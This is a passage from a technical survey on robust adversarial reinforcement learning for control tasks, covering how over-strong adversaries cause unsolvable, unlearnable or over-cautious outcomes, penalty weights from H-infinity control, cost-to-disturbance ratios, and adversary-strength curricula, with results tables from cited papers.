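An adversary that is too strong can make a task unsolvable or unlearnable, or leave the agent with an over-cautious policy. These problems share some symptoms but need different remedies.

| Result | Does a successful policy exist? | Return against the training adversary | Return without an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable task | No | Stays near the minimum, however long training lasts | Usually poor |
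| Unlearnable task | Yes, but training doesn't find it | Stays near the minimum, but may rise if training begins with a weaker adversary | Usually poor |
| Over-cautious policy | Yes, and training finds one | Acceptable | Clearly below that of an agent trained without an adversary |

In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) illustrate the unsolvable case with a pole balanced on a cart. If the adversary may choose forces so large that no policy could balance the pole, it always chooses them. The protagonist then trains only on impossible tasks and later fails even on easy ones. Lanier and colleagues call a setting of the environment feasible if some policy can achieve at least a chosen return λ in it. Their method replaces a hand-tuned force limit with a heavy penalty on the adversary for choosing an infeasible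 setting.

In an unlearnable task, a good policy exists, but the agent's early experience doesn't help find it. In the one-number system with ρ = 0.9, pushing at full force toward the target keeps the offset near zero. But the agent can recover only from offsets below 0.1, and an untrained agent that applies no force drifts past that limit in about 0.1 time units. With ρ = 0.1, the limit is 0.9 and the drift takes 2.3 time units. If the agent earns a reward only for staying within the limit until the end of the episode, almost every early episode with ρ = 0.9 returns zero. Policy-gradient methods favour actions that led to higher returns, so equal returns provide no information about how to improve the policy.

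A flat training curve therefore doesn't show whether a task is unsolvable or the agent has only failed to learn it. Tessler and colleagues' InvertedPendulum failure could be either. A single policy that succeeds at full strength, perhaps after training against a weaker adversary, proves that the task is solvable, but repeated failures don't prove that it is unsolvable. An unsolvable task needs a lower force limit, but if the agent has only failed to learn, it may be enough to start training against a weaker adversary.

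An agent can become over-cautious when the adversary can choose unsolvable tasks. Lanier and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets without knowing which one holds it. The adversary hides the bowl, and one cabinet is locked. Suppose the robot's reward is 1 for fetching the bowl, -1 for a failed attempt and 0 for not trying. If the adversary uses the locked cabinet more than half the time, the expected reward for trying is negative, so the robot learns never to try. This policy earns nothing in use, where the bowl is always within reach.

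The comparison by Nie and colleagues seems to include two different failures. They trained agents with the two methods of Tessler and colleagues and reported the better score in each test. On Walker2d, the return without attacks was 2616, compared with 3953 for TD3, the standard learning algorithm used as a baseline. Under the strongest attack, the return was 1070, compared with 740 for TD3. These agents performed worse without attacks but gained some robustness, as an over-cautious policy does.

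On Ant, adversarial training reduced the return without attacks from 5548 to 705. Under the strongest attack, the adversarially trained agent scored 56 and the baseline scored 719. HalfCheetah showed the same pattern. Doing worse than the baseline even under attack suggests that the agents failed to learn, not that they became cautious. An overly strong adversary is one possible cause. Another is that Nie and colleagues may have tuned the older methods less carefully than their own, since the original experiments found improvements on most tasks.

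### Disturbances that change too fast

A cap on each step can still leave the adversary too strong if it may change its action completely from one step to the next. Researchers on robust Markov decision processes, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set, call the assumption that allows this rectangularity. In its most common form, the adversary chooses separately for each state-action pair, so its choice for one pair doesn't restrict its choice for any other.

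The assumption is popular because it makes the worst case easy to compute. The value of a state is the best the agent can guarantee for one step's reward plus the discounted value of the next state. When the choices are independent, an algorithm can find the worst transition for each step separately. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of the field, says that the tractability of these problems depends heavily on rectangularity, and that a weaker form, which requires independence only between states, generally gives less conservative policies. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) argues that problems without the assumption are still worth solving because they allow narrower uncertainty sets.

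*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the objection with a pendulum of uncertain mass and length. Under rectangularity, the pendulum may be heavy and short at one step and light and long at the next. Real pendulums wear or stretch slowly, so an agent trained for sudden changes guards against situations that may never occur. The action-robust methods of Tessler and colleagues make the same assumption, and the force-limited adversary of Pinto and colleagues can also reverse its push at every step.

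Zouitine and colleagues keep the range of the uncertain parameters ψ and limit how fast they can change:

‖ψₜ₊₁ − ψₜ‖ ≤ L.

The adversary's action is now the change in ψ, which can't exceed L.

Limiting how fast the wind can change can greatly reduce the worst offset of the first section's drone, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ. Suppose the wind is at most 1 in size. If it can change freely, the best rule for keeping the worst offset small is u = −x, and a full gust still leaves the drone 1 unit off target. If the wind can change by at most 0.01 per step, the agent can work out the last gust from the current state and the previous state and action, then choose u to cancel both the current offset and a repeat of that gust. The next offset is then only the change in the wind, at most 0.01.

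A limit on how fast the disturbance can change does not help against a steady push. In the system with bounded control, a constant wind of ρ = 1 satisfies any limit L, and the agent still loses. Coupling the disturbance over time can therefore reduce over-caution, but it doesn't replace a sound force limit.

Their theory guarantees that value iteration, the step-by-step computation of state values, converges if the agent observes the current parameters. They also tested agents that see the previous state and action, and agents that see only the current state. The experiments used five simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters scaled from 0 to 1. During training L was 0.001, so a parameter needed at least 1,000 steps to cross its range.

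The results in the table are averaged over the five robots and ten random seeds, for agents that see only the current state. A score of 0 matches TD3 trained without an adversary, and 1 matches M2TD3, an earlier method that trains against worst-case parameters. RARL is the method of Pinto and colleagues. Domain randomization trains on randomly drawn parameters with no adversary.

| Training method | Worst case, slowly changing parameters | Worst case, fixed parameters | Average, fixed parameters |
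|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| RARL with coupling | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 with coupling | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |

Coupling improved both adversarial methods under slow changes and nearly tripled M2TD3's average score with no loss in its mean worst case. The first column favours the coupled agents, because its test adversary obeyed the same limit L as their training adversary. Results also varied widely between robots around these means. On Ant, coupling reduced M2TD3's worst-case score for fixed parameters from 1.00 to −0.06, which eliminated its advantage over ordinary training. Under slow changes, RARL with coupling did no better than domain randomization, which uses no adversary.

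Access to the previous state and action, which helped the drone so much, lowered the mean score of coupled M2TD3 under slow changes from 2.90 to 2.10. The whole drop came from one robot, Humanoid. Without it, the mean would have risen from 2.6 to 3.0.

*Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) had earlier treated coupled disturbances as a game of incomplete information. Agents trained by approximating an equilibrium of that game resisted both coupled and independent disturbances better than agents trained with earlier methods.

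The designer of a coupled adversary must choose both L and the range of the disturbance. Zouitine and colleagues tested their agents on parameters that changed at random by up to 0.1 per step, 100 times the L used in training, and the coupled agents still outperformed agents trained with standard methods. This suggests some tolerance for a poor choice of L, although random changes are a much milder test than changes of the same size chosen by an adversary.

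## Penalty weights and cost ratios in deep reinforcement learning

A designer can also use the disturbance penalty from H-infinity control in the learned game, by adding a weight times the squared disturbance to the reward that the adversary tries to lower. This penalty weight corresponds to γ², but without a model the designer can't compute γ* to check whether the weight is large enough.

Morimoto and Doya (2005) treated the H-infinity problem as a continuous-time game, solved for the game's value, and used it to update both players' policies (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*). Early methods of this kind were mostly limited to systems with few state variables, because the equation for the game's value becomes intractable in high dimensions (Lee and Lee, 2026, *Taming the Adversary*). Later methods use neural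 networks instead of solving that equation.

### A fixed weight in a stability condition

Some of these methods build on the function V(x) = Px², the value of the linear game. When the controller plays its best rule at a given γ, the following holds at every step for every disturbance:

V(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ) ≤ γ²wₜ² − (xₜ² + uₜ²).

This is called a dissipation inequality. Summing it over a whole run leaves only the final V minus the initial V on the left. If the system starts at rest on its target, the initial V is zero and the final V can't be negative, so the total cost is at most γ² times the disturbance energy. Any nonnegative function that is zero at the target and satisfies the inequality gives the same bound, even if the system is nonlinear.

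Han, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, look for such a function with a neural network. They call it a Lyapunov function, the general name for a function whose decrease shows that a system is settling. Three networks learn together:

1. The Lyapunov network learns to predict the cost over a short horizon, set to 10 steps.
2. The controller learns to satisfy the inequality on recorded steps. A Lagrange multiplier, which the algorithm adjusts automatically, sets how heavily violations count.
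3. The adversary learns to maximize the cost minus the penalty on its disturbance.

Han and colleagues keep the penalty weight fixed at 1 and cap the disturbance at 5, a quarter of the controller's maximum force of 20.

The cap matters because their formula penalizes the size of the disturbance, not its square. In their theory the cost is a distance, so cost and penalty grow at the same rate, but their experiment uses a quadratic cost. For the one-number drone with k = 1, a single push w adds 2w² to the cost. With a penalty of 3w², no push benefits the adversary. With a penalty of 3|w|, every push larger than 1.5 does, and the net gain grows without limit as the push gets larger. A penalty on size therefore discourages small disturbances, and only the cap limits large ones.

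Han and colleagues prove that a controller is stable and has a bounded ratio of cost to disturbance under these conditions:

- The distribution of states settles down in the long run.
- The starting states cover every state whose cost is below some bound.
- The Lyapunov function lies between two positive multiples of the current cost.
- A version of the inequality, averaged over the states the system visits, holds for all disturbances up to some size.

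Training doesn't establish these conditions, because the controller learns from recorded disturbances, which may not include the worst ones. The third condition also fails in the paper's own cart-pole test, where the cost depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle but not on their speeds. If the cart is centred and the pole is upright but already tipping, the current cost is zero and the cost over the next ten steps is positive, so no multiple of the current cost can bound the function from above. The theorem therefore motivates the method but doesn't certify the trained controller.

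Han and colleagues' controller still performed well in experiments. They hit the cart with a single impulse of 80 to 120, four to six times the controller's maximum force and at least 16 times the largest disturbance in training. Across ten random seeds, their controller dropped the pole less often than RARL and ordinary reinforcement learning. It also beat LQR and model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model, even though both used an exact model of the system. When Han and colleagues instead changed the pole's length and the cart's mass, in most settings their controller never dropped the pole. They don't report results for other penalty weights, so it's unclear how much the choice of 1 mattered.

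Zhai and colleagues also keep the weight constant, but they apply the dissipation inequality to both agents. They reason that when a system is hard to stabilize, an adversary learns to destabilize it faster than a controller learns to stabilize it. They therefore subtract a multiple of the amount by which the inequality is violated from each agent's objective. This penalty pushes the controller toward stability and discourages the adversary from making updates that would destabilize the system.

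They prove that if the inequality holds for a suitable Lyapunov function, the ratio of the reward signal to the disturbance is bounded. The proof assumes bounded rewards and a long-run distribution of states. It also requires the Lyapunov function to lie between two positive multiples of the reward. Two features of the method make this hard to apply:

- The bound limits the reward signal, which makes sense if that signal measures an error. A robot that earns reward for running fast collects plenty of it with no disturbance at all, so it can't meet the bound.
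- The network that approximates the Lyapunov function learns the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action. Advantages average to zero in each state, so some are negative unless all are zero, but the theorem needs a function that is never negative.

In practice, the constraint acts as an extra training penalty, and it seems to help. Zhai and colleagues tested trained agents on 100 combinations of body masses, with seven random seeds per method. PPO is a standard policy-gradient algorithm, trained here without an adversary. The noisy action-robust method is the blending version from Tessler and colleagues.

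| Success rate (%) | PPO | RARL | Noisy action-robust | With the dissipation constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 59.2 | 72.8 | 71.2 | 77.1 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 36.3 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 44.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 66.7 | 82.5 | 46.8 | 87.3 |
| Hopper | 14.6 | 20.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 |

The gain over RARL is 4 to 5 percentage points on three tasks and 18 on Hopper. The noisy action-robust method did worse than PPO on three of the four tasks, which is consistent with the signs of an overly strong adversary described in the previous section. Zhai and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter with a policy trained only in simulation, and the policy outperformed a conventional feedback controller.

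Long and co-workers applied H-infinity ideas to walking robots in 2024. In *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, Lee and Lee describe the method as solving two separate constrained optimization problems, using ideas from PPO, to make four-legged robots robust to external disturbances. They write that the constraints regulate how the policy and the disturbance generator interact, and that constraint-based methods of this kind take extra computation and need delicate tuning.

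### A weight that adjusts during training

*Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* changes the penalty weight as training proceeds. The method keeps a running estimate of

J = (discounted cost) − γ² × (discounted disturbance energy)

and after each update changes γ by a small multiple of J. If J is positive, the disturbance causes more cost than it pays for, so γ rises and the adversary gets weaker. If J is negative, γ falls and the adversary gets stronger. The rule comes to rest where J = 0, and γ² then equals the ratio of cost to disturbance energy under the current policies.

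If J is zero or negative when training ends, that ratio is at most γ² for the disturbances the trained adversary produces. A better adversary might reach a higher ratio, so this is not an H-infinity guarantee, which must hold for all disturbances.

The rule is also sensitive to constants in the cost. In the paper's test task, a simulated quadrotor follows a moving target, and the cost includes a fixed negative amount at every step. In an episode of fixed length, this constant does not change which policy is best, but it lowers J. Once the total cost is negative, J is negative at every γ, and the rule keeps lowering γ, which strengthens the adversary, regardless of how well the controller attenuates disturbances. The trained controller's average total cost was negative in every wind test, from −9.20 to −4.46. If it was also negative against the training adversary, γ fell for a reason unrelated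 to robustness.

The controller had the lowest total cost of the five methods in every test. The tests used random winds of up to 5, 10, 15 or 20 m/s on three flight paths. The table gives the results on the first path for the controller and for DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard algorithm for continuous actions.

| Maximum wind | Total cost, new method | Total cost, DDPG | Position error, new method | Position error, DDPG |
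|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | −9.20 | −7.63 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 10 m/s | −9.00 | −7.41 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 15 m/s | −8.49 | −5.95 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 20 m/s | −5.04 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

DDPG tracked the target more closely in light winds but lost that advantage as the wind grew stronger. The comparison in strong winds favours the new method, because the other four methods trained only with random winds of up to 5 m/s, after stronger winds kept them from learning reasonable policies.

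The paper also reports an "H∞ norm" for each controller, calculated as the ratio of cost to squared wind, averaged over random winds rather than taken at the worst case. This ratio depends on the strength of the wind. For the new method on the first path, it is 247 at 5 m/s and 59 at 15 m/s, whereas in a linear system that starts at rest, scaling the wind would not change it. The new method usually has the lowest ratio, but on the first path at 20 m/s its ratio is 140 and DDPG's is 77.

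### Why a workable weight is not enough

Training can fail even when the penalty weight is well above the critical value. Zhang, Hu and Başar show this in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) for linear systems with quadratic costs, where they can calculate the right answer. They study Pinto and colleagues' alternating scheme and give both players exact gradients.

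Their example has a single state. With signs arranged so that a positive k pushes the state back toward the target and a positive ℓ pushes it away, the closed loop is

xₜ₊₁ = (2.7 − 0.45k + 0.15ℓ)xₜ.

The controller's action has size kx and the disturbance has size ℓx. Each step adds (1 + k²)x² to the cost and subtracts a disturbance penalty of 2.07ℓ²x², so γ is 1.44. The Riccati condition gives γ* ≈ 0.91, well below 1.44, so the game has a solution. The equilibrium is k = 5.50 and ℓ = 0.88.

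The first failure comes from the starting controller. Suppose training begins at k = 4.6 with no disturbance. The loop is stable, since each step multiplies the offset by 0.63. The adversary then improves while k stays fixed. At ℓ = 2.47, the disturbance cancels the decay and the offset stays constant. Each step then adds 22.2x² to the cost, while the penalty on the disturbance subtracts only 12.6x², so the adversary's objective grows for as long as the run continues. This objective has no maximum, and the adversary's updates drive the loop into instability. Zhang and colleagues find that this happens even when the updates are extremely small.

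At the equilibrium gain, holding the offset constant takes ℓ = 5.15, so the same attack incurs a penalty of 55.1x² per step and causes only 31.2x² of damage. The H-infinity norms at the two starting points are 1.91 for k = 4.6, which is above γ = 1.44, and 1.08 for k = 5.50. Any k between 3.78 and 8.22 stabilizes the undisturbed system, but only values between about 4.95 and 6.66 keep the norm below γ, so a controller that works well without disturbances can be an unsafe starting point.

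The second failure comes from the update schedule. Suppose training starts at k = 6.6, inside the safe range. This controller overshoots slightly, multiplying the offset by −0.27, and the adversary's best reply is to amplify the overshoot with ℓ = −2.56. The loop remains stable. Now the adversary's rule stays fixed while the controller improves. Under that rule, the disturbance pays 13.6x² at every step, so the controller's net cost per step is

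(1 + k² − 13.6)x².

This is negative when k is below 3.55. The controller can then lower its total cost by letting the offset persist, because a larger offset increases the penalty on the disturbance. As k falls toward 2.92, the offset decays more and more slowly and the total cost falls without limit, so the controller learns to destabilize the system. This works only if the adversary keeps following a losing rule, as in the earlier continuous-time example where the controller stopped acting.

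To avoid both failures, Zhang and colleagues propose two nested loops:

1. Start from a controller whose norm is below γ.
2. Hold the controller fixed and train the adversary until it reaches its best reply.
3. Take one small step to improve the controller.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

A proof for linear systems with quadratic costs and exact gradients shows that the norm stays below γ throughout and that the controller converges to the optimum, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N over N controller steps.

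Simpler schedules often work too. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, alternating single updates converged from a safe start, and updating both players at the same time usually did. But some schedules with several adversary updates per controller update failed even from a safe start. The researchers don't know exactly which starting conditions these simpler methods need.

If the available controller isn't safe, they first adjust it to lower its norm. In the example, they began at k = 4.6, estimated how small changes in k affected the norm, and moved k until the norm was below γ. Alternating single updates then converged quickly. The adjustment requires measuring the norm, which is easy with a linear model and much harder for a neural network controlling a robot. When a deep learning method with a penalty weight fails, the designer therefore can't tell from the failure alone whether the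 problem was too low a weight, the starting controller, or the update schedule.

### Dividing cost by disturbance energy

Lee and Lee remove the penalty weight altogether. In their method, called cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), the controller minimizes and the adversary maximizes

J₁/J₂,

where J₁ is the expected discounted cost and J₂ the expected discounted sum of squared disturbances. If the system starts at rest, later steps count in full and the adversary may choose any disturbance, the largest value of this ratio is the square of the H-infinity norm.

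The gradient of a ratio is awkward to estimate from samples, so Lee and Lee take the logarithm, ln J₁ − ln J₂. The logarithm always rises with its argument, so this leaves the best strategies unchanged. It requires both quantities to be positive. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to a player's own parameters, the two updates follow

- controller: ∇J₁/J₁, which it moves against;
- adversary: ∇J₁/J₁ − ∇J₂/J₂, which it moves along.

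Each term in the adversary's gradient is a relative change. A stronger disturbance helps the adversary only if it raises the cost by a larger percentage than it raises the disturbance energy. If the cost is 10 and the energy is 4, a change that raises the energy by 1, or 25 percent, has to raise the cost by more than 2.5.

The adversary would face the same decision with a penalty weight of 10/4 = 2.5. In general, multiplying the adversary's gradient by J₁ gives ∇J₁ − (J₁/J₂)∇J₂, which is the gradient of the game with penalty weight γ² = J₁/J₂. CoDRA therefore resets the penalty weight at every update to the current ratio, which the quadrotor method approaches in small steps. CoDRA's gradients also don't depend on the units of cost. Multiplying every cost by 10 leaves both gradients unchanged, whereas a fixed penalty weight would have to be 10 times larger.

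The controller's gradient contains no disturbance term, so it points in the same direction as the gradient of the cost alone. Dividing by J₁ changes only its size. A controller trained this way can't gain by making the adversary incur a larger penalty, as it could in the schedule failure above. Lee and Lee therefore attribute any added robustness to the adversary's changed incentive.

In practice, one network estimates the cost and another the squared disturbance. The algorithm divides each gradient by the average estimate over a batch of recorded steps, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero.

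The ratio doesn't always limit the force. In a linear system that starts at rest, scaling the disturbance leaves the ratio unchanged, so the objective doesn't favour any particular size. Lee and Lee also cap the force, at 2.5 in one task and 5 in the other, so the designer still has to choose a limit.

When failure carries a large extra cost, the ratio is highest for the weakest disturbance that causes failure. The earlier gust, for example, causes damage of 2 per unit of energy, plus 100 if its energy reaches 4, enough to push the drone into a wall. The ratio is 2 for weaker gusts, 27 at an energy of exactly 4, and about 13 at an energy of 9. The adversary therefore chooses an energy of 4, without any search for a suitable penalty weight.

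A cost that arises even without a disturbance has the opposite effect. If the drone starts 3 units from its mark and receives a push w, the ratio is (3 + w)²/w². This is 16 at w = 1 and 961 at w = 0.1, so the adversary does best by barely pushing. The H-infinity norm avoids this problem because it is defined for a system that starts at rest. Lee and Lee's episodes start very close to the upright position, which keeps the unavoidable cost small. A large unavoidable cost would give the adversary a reason to shrink its disturbance, and so would adding a constant to make a negative cost positive. Lee and Lee leave tasks with negative costs to future work.

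They also leave formal guarantees on disturbance attenuation to future work. The ratio resembles the H-infinity criterion, but a low ratio in training does not provide an H-infinity guarantee, because the ratio depends on how well the adversary has learned.

### Results on two pendulum tasks

Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on two simulated tasks. In the first, a cart balances one pole for 100 steps while the adversary pushes sideways on the pole. A fall doesn't end the episode. In the second, the cart balances two linked poles for up to 200 steps while the adversary pushes sideways on the upper pole. The episode ends with a penalty of 10 if the tip drops to a height of 1 metre.

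There were six baselines, all built on DDPG:

- DDPG with no disturbance
- DDPG with random masses in each episode (domain randomization)
- RARL, with the same force and cap as CoDRA's adversary but no penalty
- the two action-robust methods of Tessler and colleagues, with α = 0.1
- DDPG with a random sideways force at every step, included to check whether the force has to be learned

Lee and Lee trained each method with 20 random seeds, then tested it without the learned adversary, either applying a constant sideways force or changing the masses. The table compares CoDRA's mean cost with that of the best baseline in each test. The t-value is the difference between the means divided by its standard error. Negative values favour CoDRA, and values beyond ±2 correspond roughly to p < 0.05, without correction for multiple comparisons.

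| Task | Test | CoDRA | Best baseline | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | No force | 0.08 | 0.91 (random force) | −4.1 |
| Double pendulum | Force 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random force) | −5.9 |
| Double pendulum | Force 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) | −6.8 |
| Double pendulum | Force 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) | −2.1 |
| Double pendulum | Average over all masses | 0.89 | 1.28 (random force) | −1.3 |
| Double pendulum | Light lower pole, heavy upper pole | 6.17 | 1.65 (random replacement of actions) | +4.6 |
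| Single pendulum | No force | 1.91 | 0.59 (RARL) | +1.5 |
| Single pendulum | Force 6 | 34.14 | 28.48 (RARL) | +0.9 |
| Single pendulum | Average over all masses | 6.77 | 3.17 (random masses) | +2.0 |

On the double pendulum, CoDRA clearly did best up to a force of 4. At that force it fell in 8 percent of episodes, compared with 54 to 100 percent for the five main baselines, which exclude the random-force control. At a force of 6, beyond the training cap, it fell in 78 percent of episodes. Its advantage under changed masses is less certain. It had the lowest cost in eight of the nine mass combinations but did much worse than the action-robust baseline in the ninth, and its average cost isn't statistically distinguishable from that of training with random forces.

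CoDRA had no advantage on the single pendulum. Its cost without a force was about three times that of RARL or plain DDPG, though the difference isn't statistically significant because CoDRA's results varied so much (mean 1.91, standard deviation 3.92). Since the cost can't be negative, a spread this large suggests that a few seeds had very poor results.

Lee and Lee suggest that the benefit grows with the damage an unregulated adversary would do. The controller recovers easily on the single pendulum, but on the double pendulum a strong adversary can cause falls from which the controller can't recover. The gust example suggests a related reason, since a penalty for falling gives the ratio a peak at the weakest force that causes a fall. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it has only two tasks, which differ in several ways.

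The comparison with the six baselines also can't show that the ratio beats a well-chosen penalty weight, because none of them uses one. The closest baseline, RARL, differs from CoDRA in its update schedule as well as in lacking the ratio. CoDRA updates both players throughout each episode, whereas RARL alternates between them in blocks of ten episodes. The schedule mattered a lot in the linear examples, so some of the difference on the double pendulum may come from the schedule rather than the ratio.

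## Raising or adapting the adversary's strength during training

Linear control shows why it can help to start with a weak adversary. For the one-number drone at γ² = 3, a policy-gradient learner can't start from the LQR gain of 0.62, because that controller's squared norm is 3.62, which is above the limit of 3. At γ² = 4 the adversary is weaker and the same gain is permitted. Learning then raises it to 0.76, the best gain for that γ. This gain is also permitted at γ² = 3, so the designer can lower γ² to 3 and let learning continue to 0.82, the same gain that a direct calculation at γ² = 3 gives.

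A neural network facing a force-limited adversary also needs some early success, since it learns nothing if every episode fails. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) saw this in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, on a sparse-reward task where a cart has to swing up a pole. Two methods that used a full-strength adversary from the start did notably poorly, which the researchers attribute to how easily an adversary can block a sparse reward.

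A training schedule that moves from easy to hard is called a curriculum. The schedules below differ in what they raise (force, skill or perturbation radius) and in what triggers the next increase.

### Raising the force limit

The simplest schedule raises the force limit in a straight line. Sheng and colleagues (2022) proposed one in *Curriculum Adversarial Training for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. In the version that Reddi and colleagues ran, training has 200 rounds and the limit in round i is

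- zero up to round 40;
- F × (i − 40)/120 between rounds 40 and 160, where F is the full force;
- F from round 160 onwards.

This schedule doesn't depend on how well the agent is doing. The force keeps rising even if the agent's performance collapses in round 80, and an agent that is ready for full force in round 60 still has to wait another 100 rounds.

Reddi and colleagues also built an automatic version that ties the force limit to the agent's return:

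1. Draw several force limits from a probability distribution whose mean starts near zero.
2. Train the adversary and then the protagonist, clipping the adversary's pushes at each drawn limit.
3. Estimate the protagonist's average return.
4. If the return is above a threshold, shift the distribution toward full force. If it is below, keep the distribution where it is or shift it back.

A cap on how far the distribution may move in one update prevents sudden jumps. The designer still has to choose the threshold and the full force F.

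### Raising the adversary's skill instead of its force

The main method in the same paper, quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), changes how well the adversary chooses its pushes and keeps the force limit fixed. An adversary that pushes at random can be a mild opponent even at full force, since its pushes partly cancel. In the unstable system x′ = x + u + w, with a wind of size 0.9 and an untrained agent that applies no force, a steady wind moves the state from the target to an offset of 0.1 in about 0.1 time units. If the wind's direction is instead redrawn at random every 0.01 time units, the typical offset takes about 0.6 time units to reach 0.1. The agent can also recover from larger offsets, because a random wind rarely opposes it for long.

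QARL controls this with a temperature T. The adversary minimizes the protagonist's return minus T times the entropy of its own policy, where entropy measures how random the policy is. Its best policy then chooses a push w with probability proportional to

exp(−R(w)/T),

where R(w) is the value of making that push now, measured by the protagonist's return and including the entropy terms for later steps. Suppose there are two possible pushes and one lowers R by 0.1 more than the other. At T = 1 the adversary chooses the more damaging push 1.1 times as often, at T = 0.05 about 7 times as often, and at T = 0.001 practically always.

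When both players choose in this way, the outcome is a quantal response equilibrium, a game theory concept for players who make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would reduce their payoff more. As both temperatures go to zero, this equilibrium approaches the saddle point of the original game. If only the adversary's temperature is high, the problem is close to ordinary reinforcement learning with random disturbances. Lowering the adversary's temperature makes the problem harder but gives more protection.

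QARL draws temperatures from a gamma distribution, a family of distributions over positive numbers, with a starting mean of 0.05 and a target mean of 0.001. After each round of training, it moves the distribution as close to the target as two conditions allow:

- The protagonist's expected return must stay at or above a threshold.
- The new distribution must stay within a set distance of the old one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

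If the return never fell below the threshold, the second condition would let the mean reach its target in about 13 updates. In practice, the temperature falls while the return is above the threshold and holds or rises while the return is below it.

Reddi and colleagues set the threshold low, at 5 on a hopping task, because a return below that indicates a catastrophically poor policy. QARL therefore stops the adversary from improving only while the agent is failing badly, and doesn't wait for the agent to master one level before moving on. The starting mean of 0.05 makes the adversary nearly random only if single pushes change the return by much less than 0.05.

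Reddi and colleagues tested QARL on 15 simulated control tasks with ten random seeds. The table gives the average change relative to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, trained without an adversary. They describe the losses in the first column as reductions in nominal performance. Robustness is the return when properties such as mass and friction differ from those in training, again with no adversary. MixedNE-LD is a variant of RARL that adds noise to the learning updates to help training escape poor solutions.

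| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Linear force schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Automatic force schedule | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Only QARL improved on both measures. Both force schedules lost more performance than RARL, which applies its full force throughout, so starting with a weak adversary is not enough by itself. The linear schedule is hard to compare with the rest because its adversary acts through the protagonist's own motors and finds each disturbance by a short gradient search instead of training a network. The automatic force schedule is easier to compare with QARL because it uses the same thresholds and kind of update. Its poor result suggests that the outcome depends on which aspect of strength the schedule raises. One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that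 a weak but well-aimed adversary teaches the agent to counter a particular small push, while a random one exposes it to large pushes from many directions.

In a second task, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze where the adversary can blow wind at it from one side. RARL produced a poor policy. With QARL, the robot learned to anchor itself with one leg and move forward with the others, and it withstood winds up to four times as strong as those in training. Of the other methods, only the automatic force schedule produced policies that sometimes reached the goal under such winds.

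QARL still needs a force limit. Reddi and colleagues set the maximum force separately for each environment, from 0.0005 on a two-link pendulum to 600 in the maze, and used small values where larger ones caused the protagonist's policy to collapse. The cap on each temperature update also needs tuning. A cap that was too tight left the adversary partly random at the end of training, while one that was too loose let the adversary's behaviour change faster than the protagonist could adapt. Reddi and colleagues found one value that worked in all environments.

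### Repeating and skipping levels

A schedule can also fail when one unlucky training run damages the agent, because every later level starts from that damaged agent. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022) addresses this problem for agents that play Atari games while an adversary alters the pixels they see. Each level raises the perturbation radius, the largest change allowed to any pixel, by 1/255 of the brightness range.

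1. Start from an agent that already withstands a small radius.
2. Train several copies of it at the next level.
3. Score each copy by its return without an adversary plus the average of its returns at this level and the one below.
4. Keep the best copy and discard the others.
5. Test the best copy at higher levels, skip those it already withstands, and repeat from step 2.

The score includes nominal performance because agents that did well without an adversary were considerably more stable in later levels.

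The table compares this method's average returns in three games, at the largest radius tested, with those from training at a single radius and from a plain rising schedule that trains once per level. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

| Method | Pong, 25/255 | Freeway, 20/255 | BankHeist, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single radius | −21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain rising schedule | −21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
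| Best of several runs, no skipping | 21.0 | 17.4 | 250.5 |
| Best of several runs, with skipping | 20.9 | 20.8 | 586.5 |

The plain schedule did help at smaller radii. On Freeway at a radius of 10/255, it scored 22.0, while training at a single radius scored zero. But the final agent performed extremely poorly, so Wu and Vorobeychik reported the best agent from any point in the schedule. Even that agent failed at the largest radius.

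Part of the gap arises because the last two rows started from agents trained with an existing robust method, which already withstood 3/255, while the other two methods started from ordinary agents. The amount of training also differs. On Pong, the version without skipping took 66 training runs and the version with skipping took about 19. A plain schedule that trains once per level needs 25 runs to reach 25/255, so a shortage of runs doesn't explain why the plain schedule did worse than the version with skipping.

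Skipping levels roughly halved the total number of runs over four games and usually produced better agents. Wu and Vorobeychik suggest that spending less time on small perturbations keeps the agent from overfitting to them. When they used PPO on two other games, training was stable enough that they needed only one run per level, rather than several copies.

### Using the cost of robustness to set the pace

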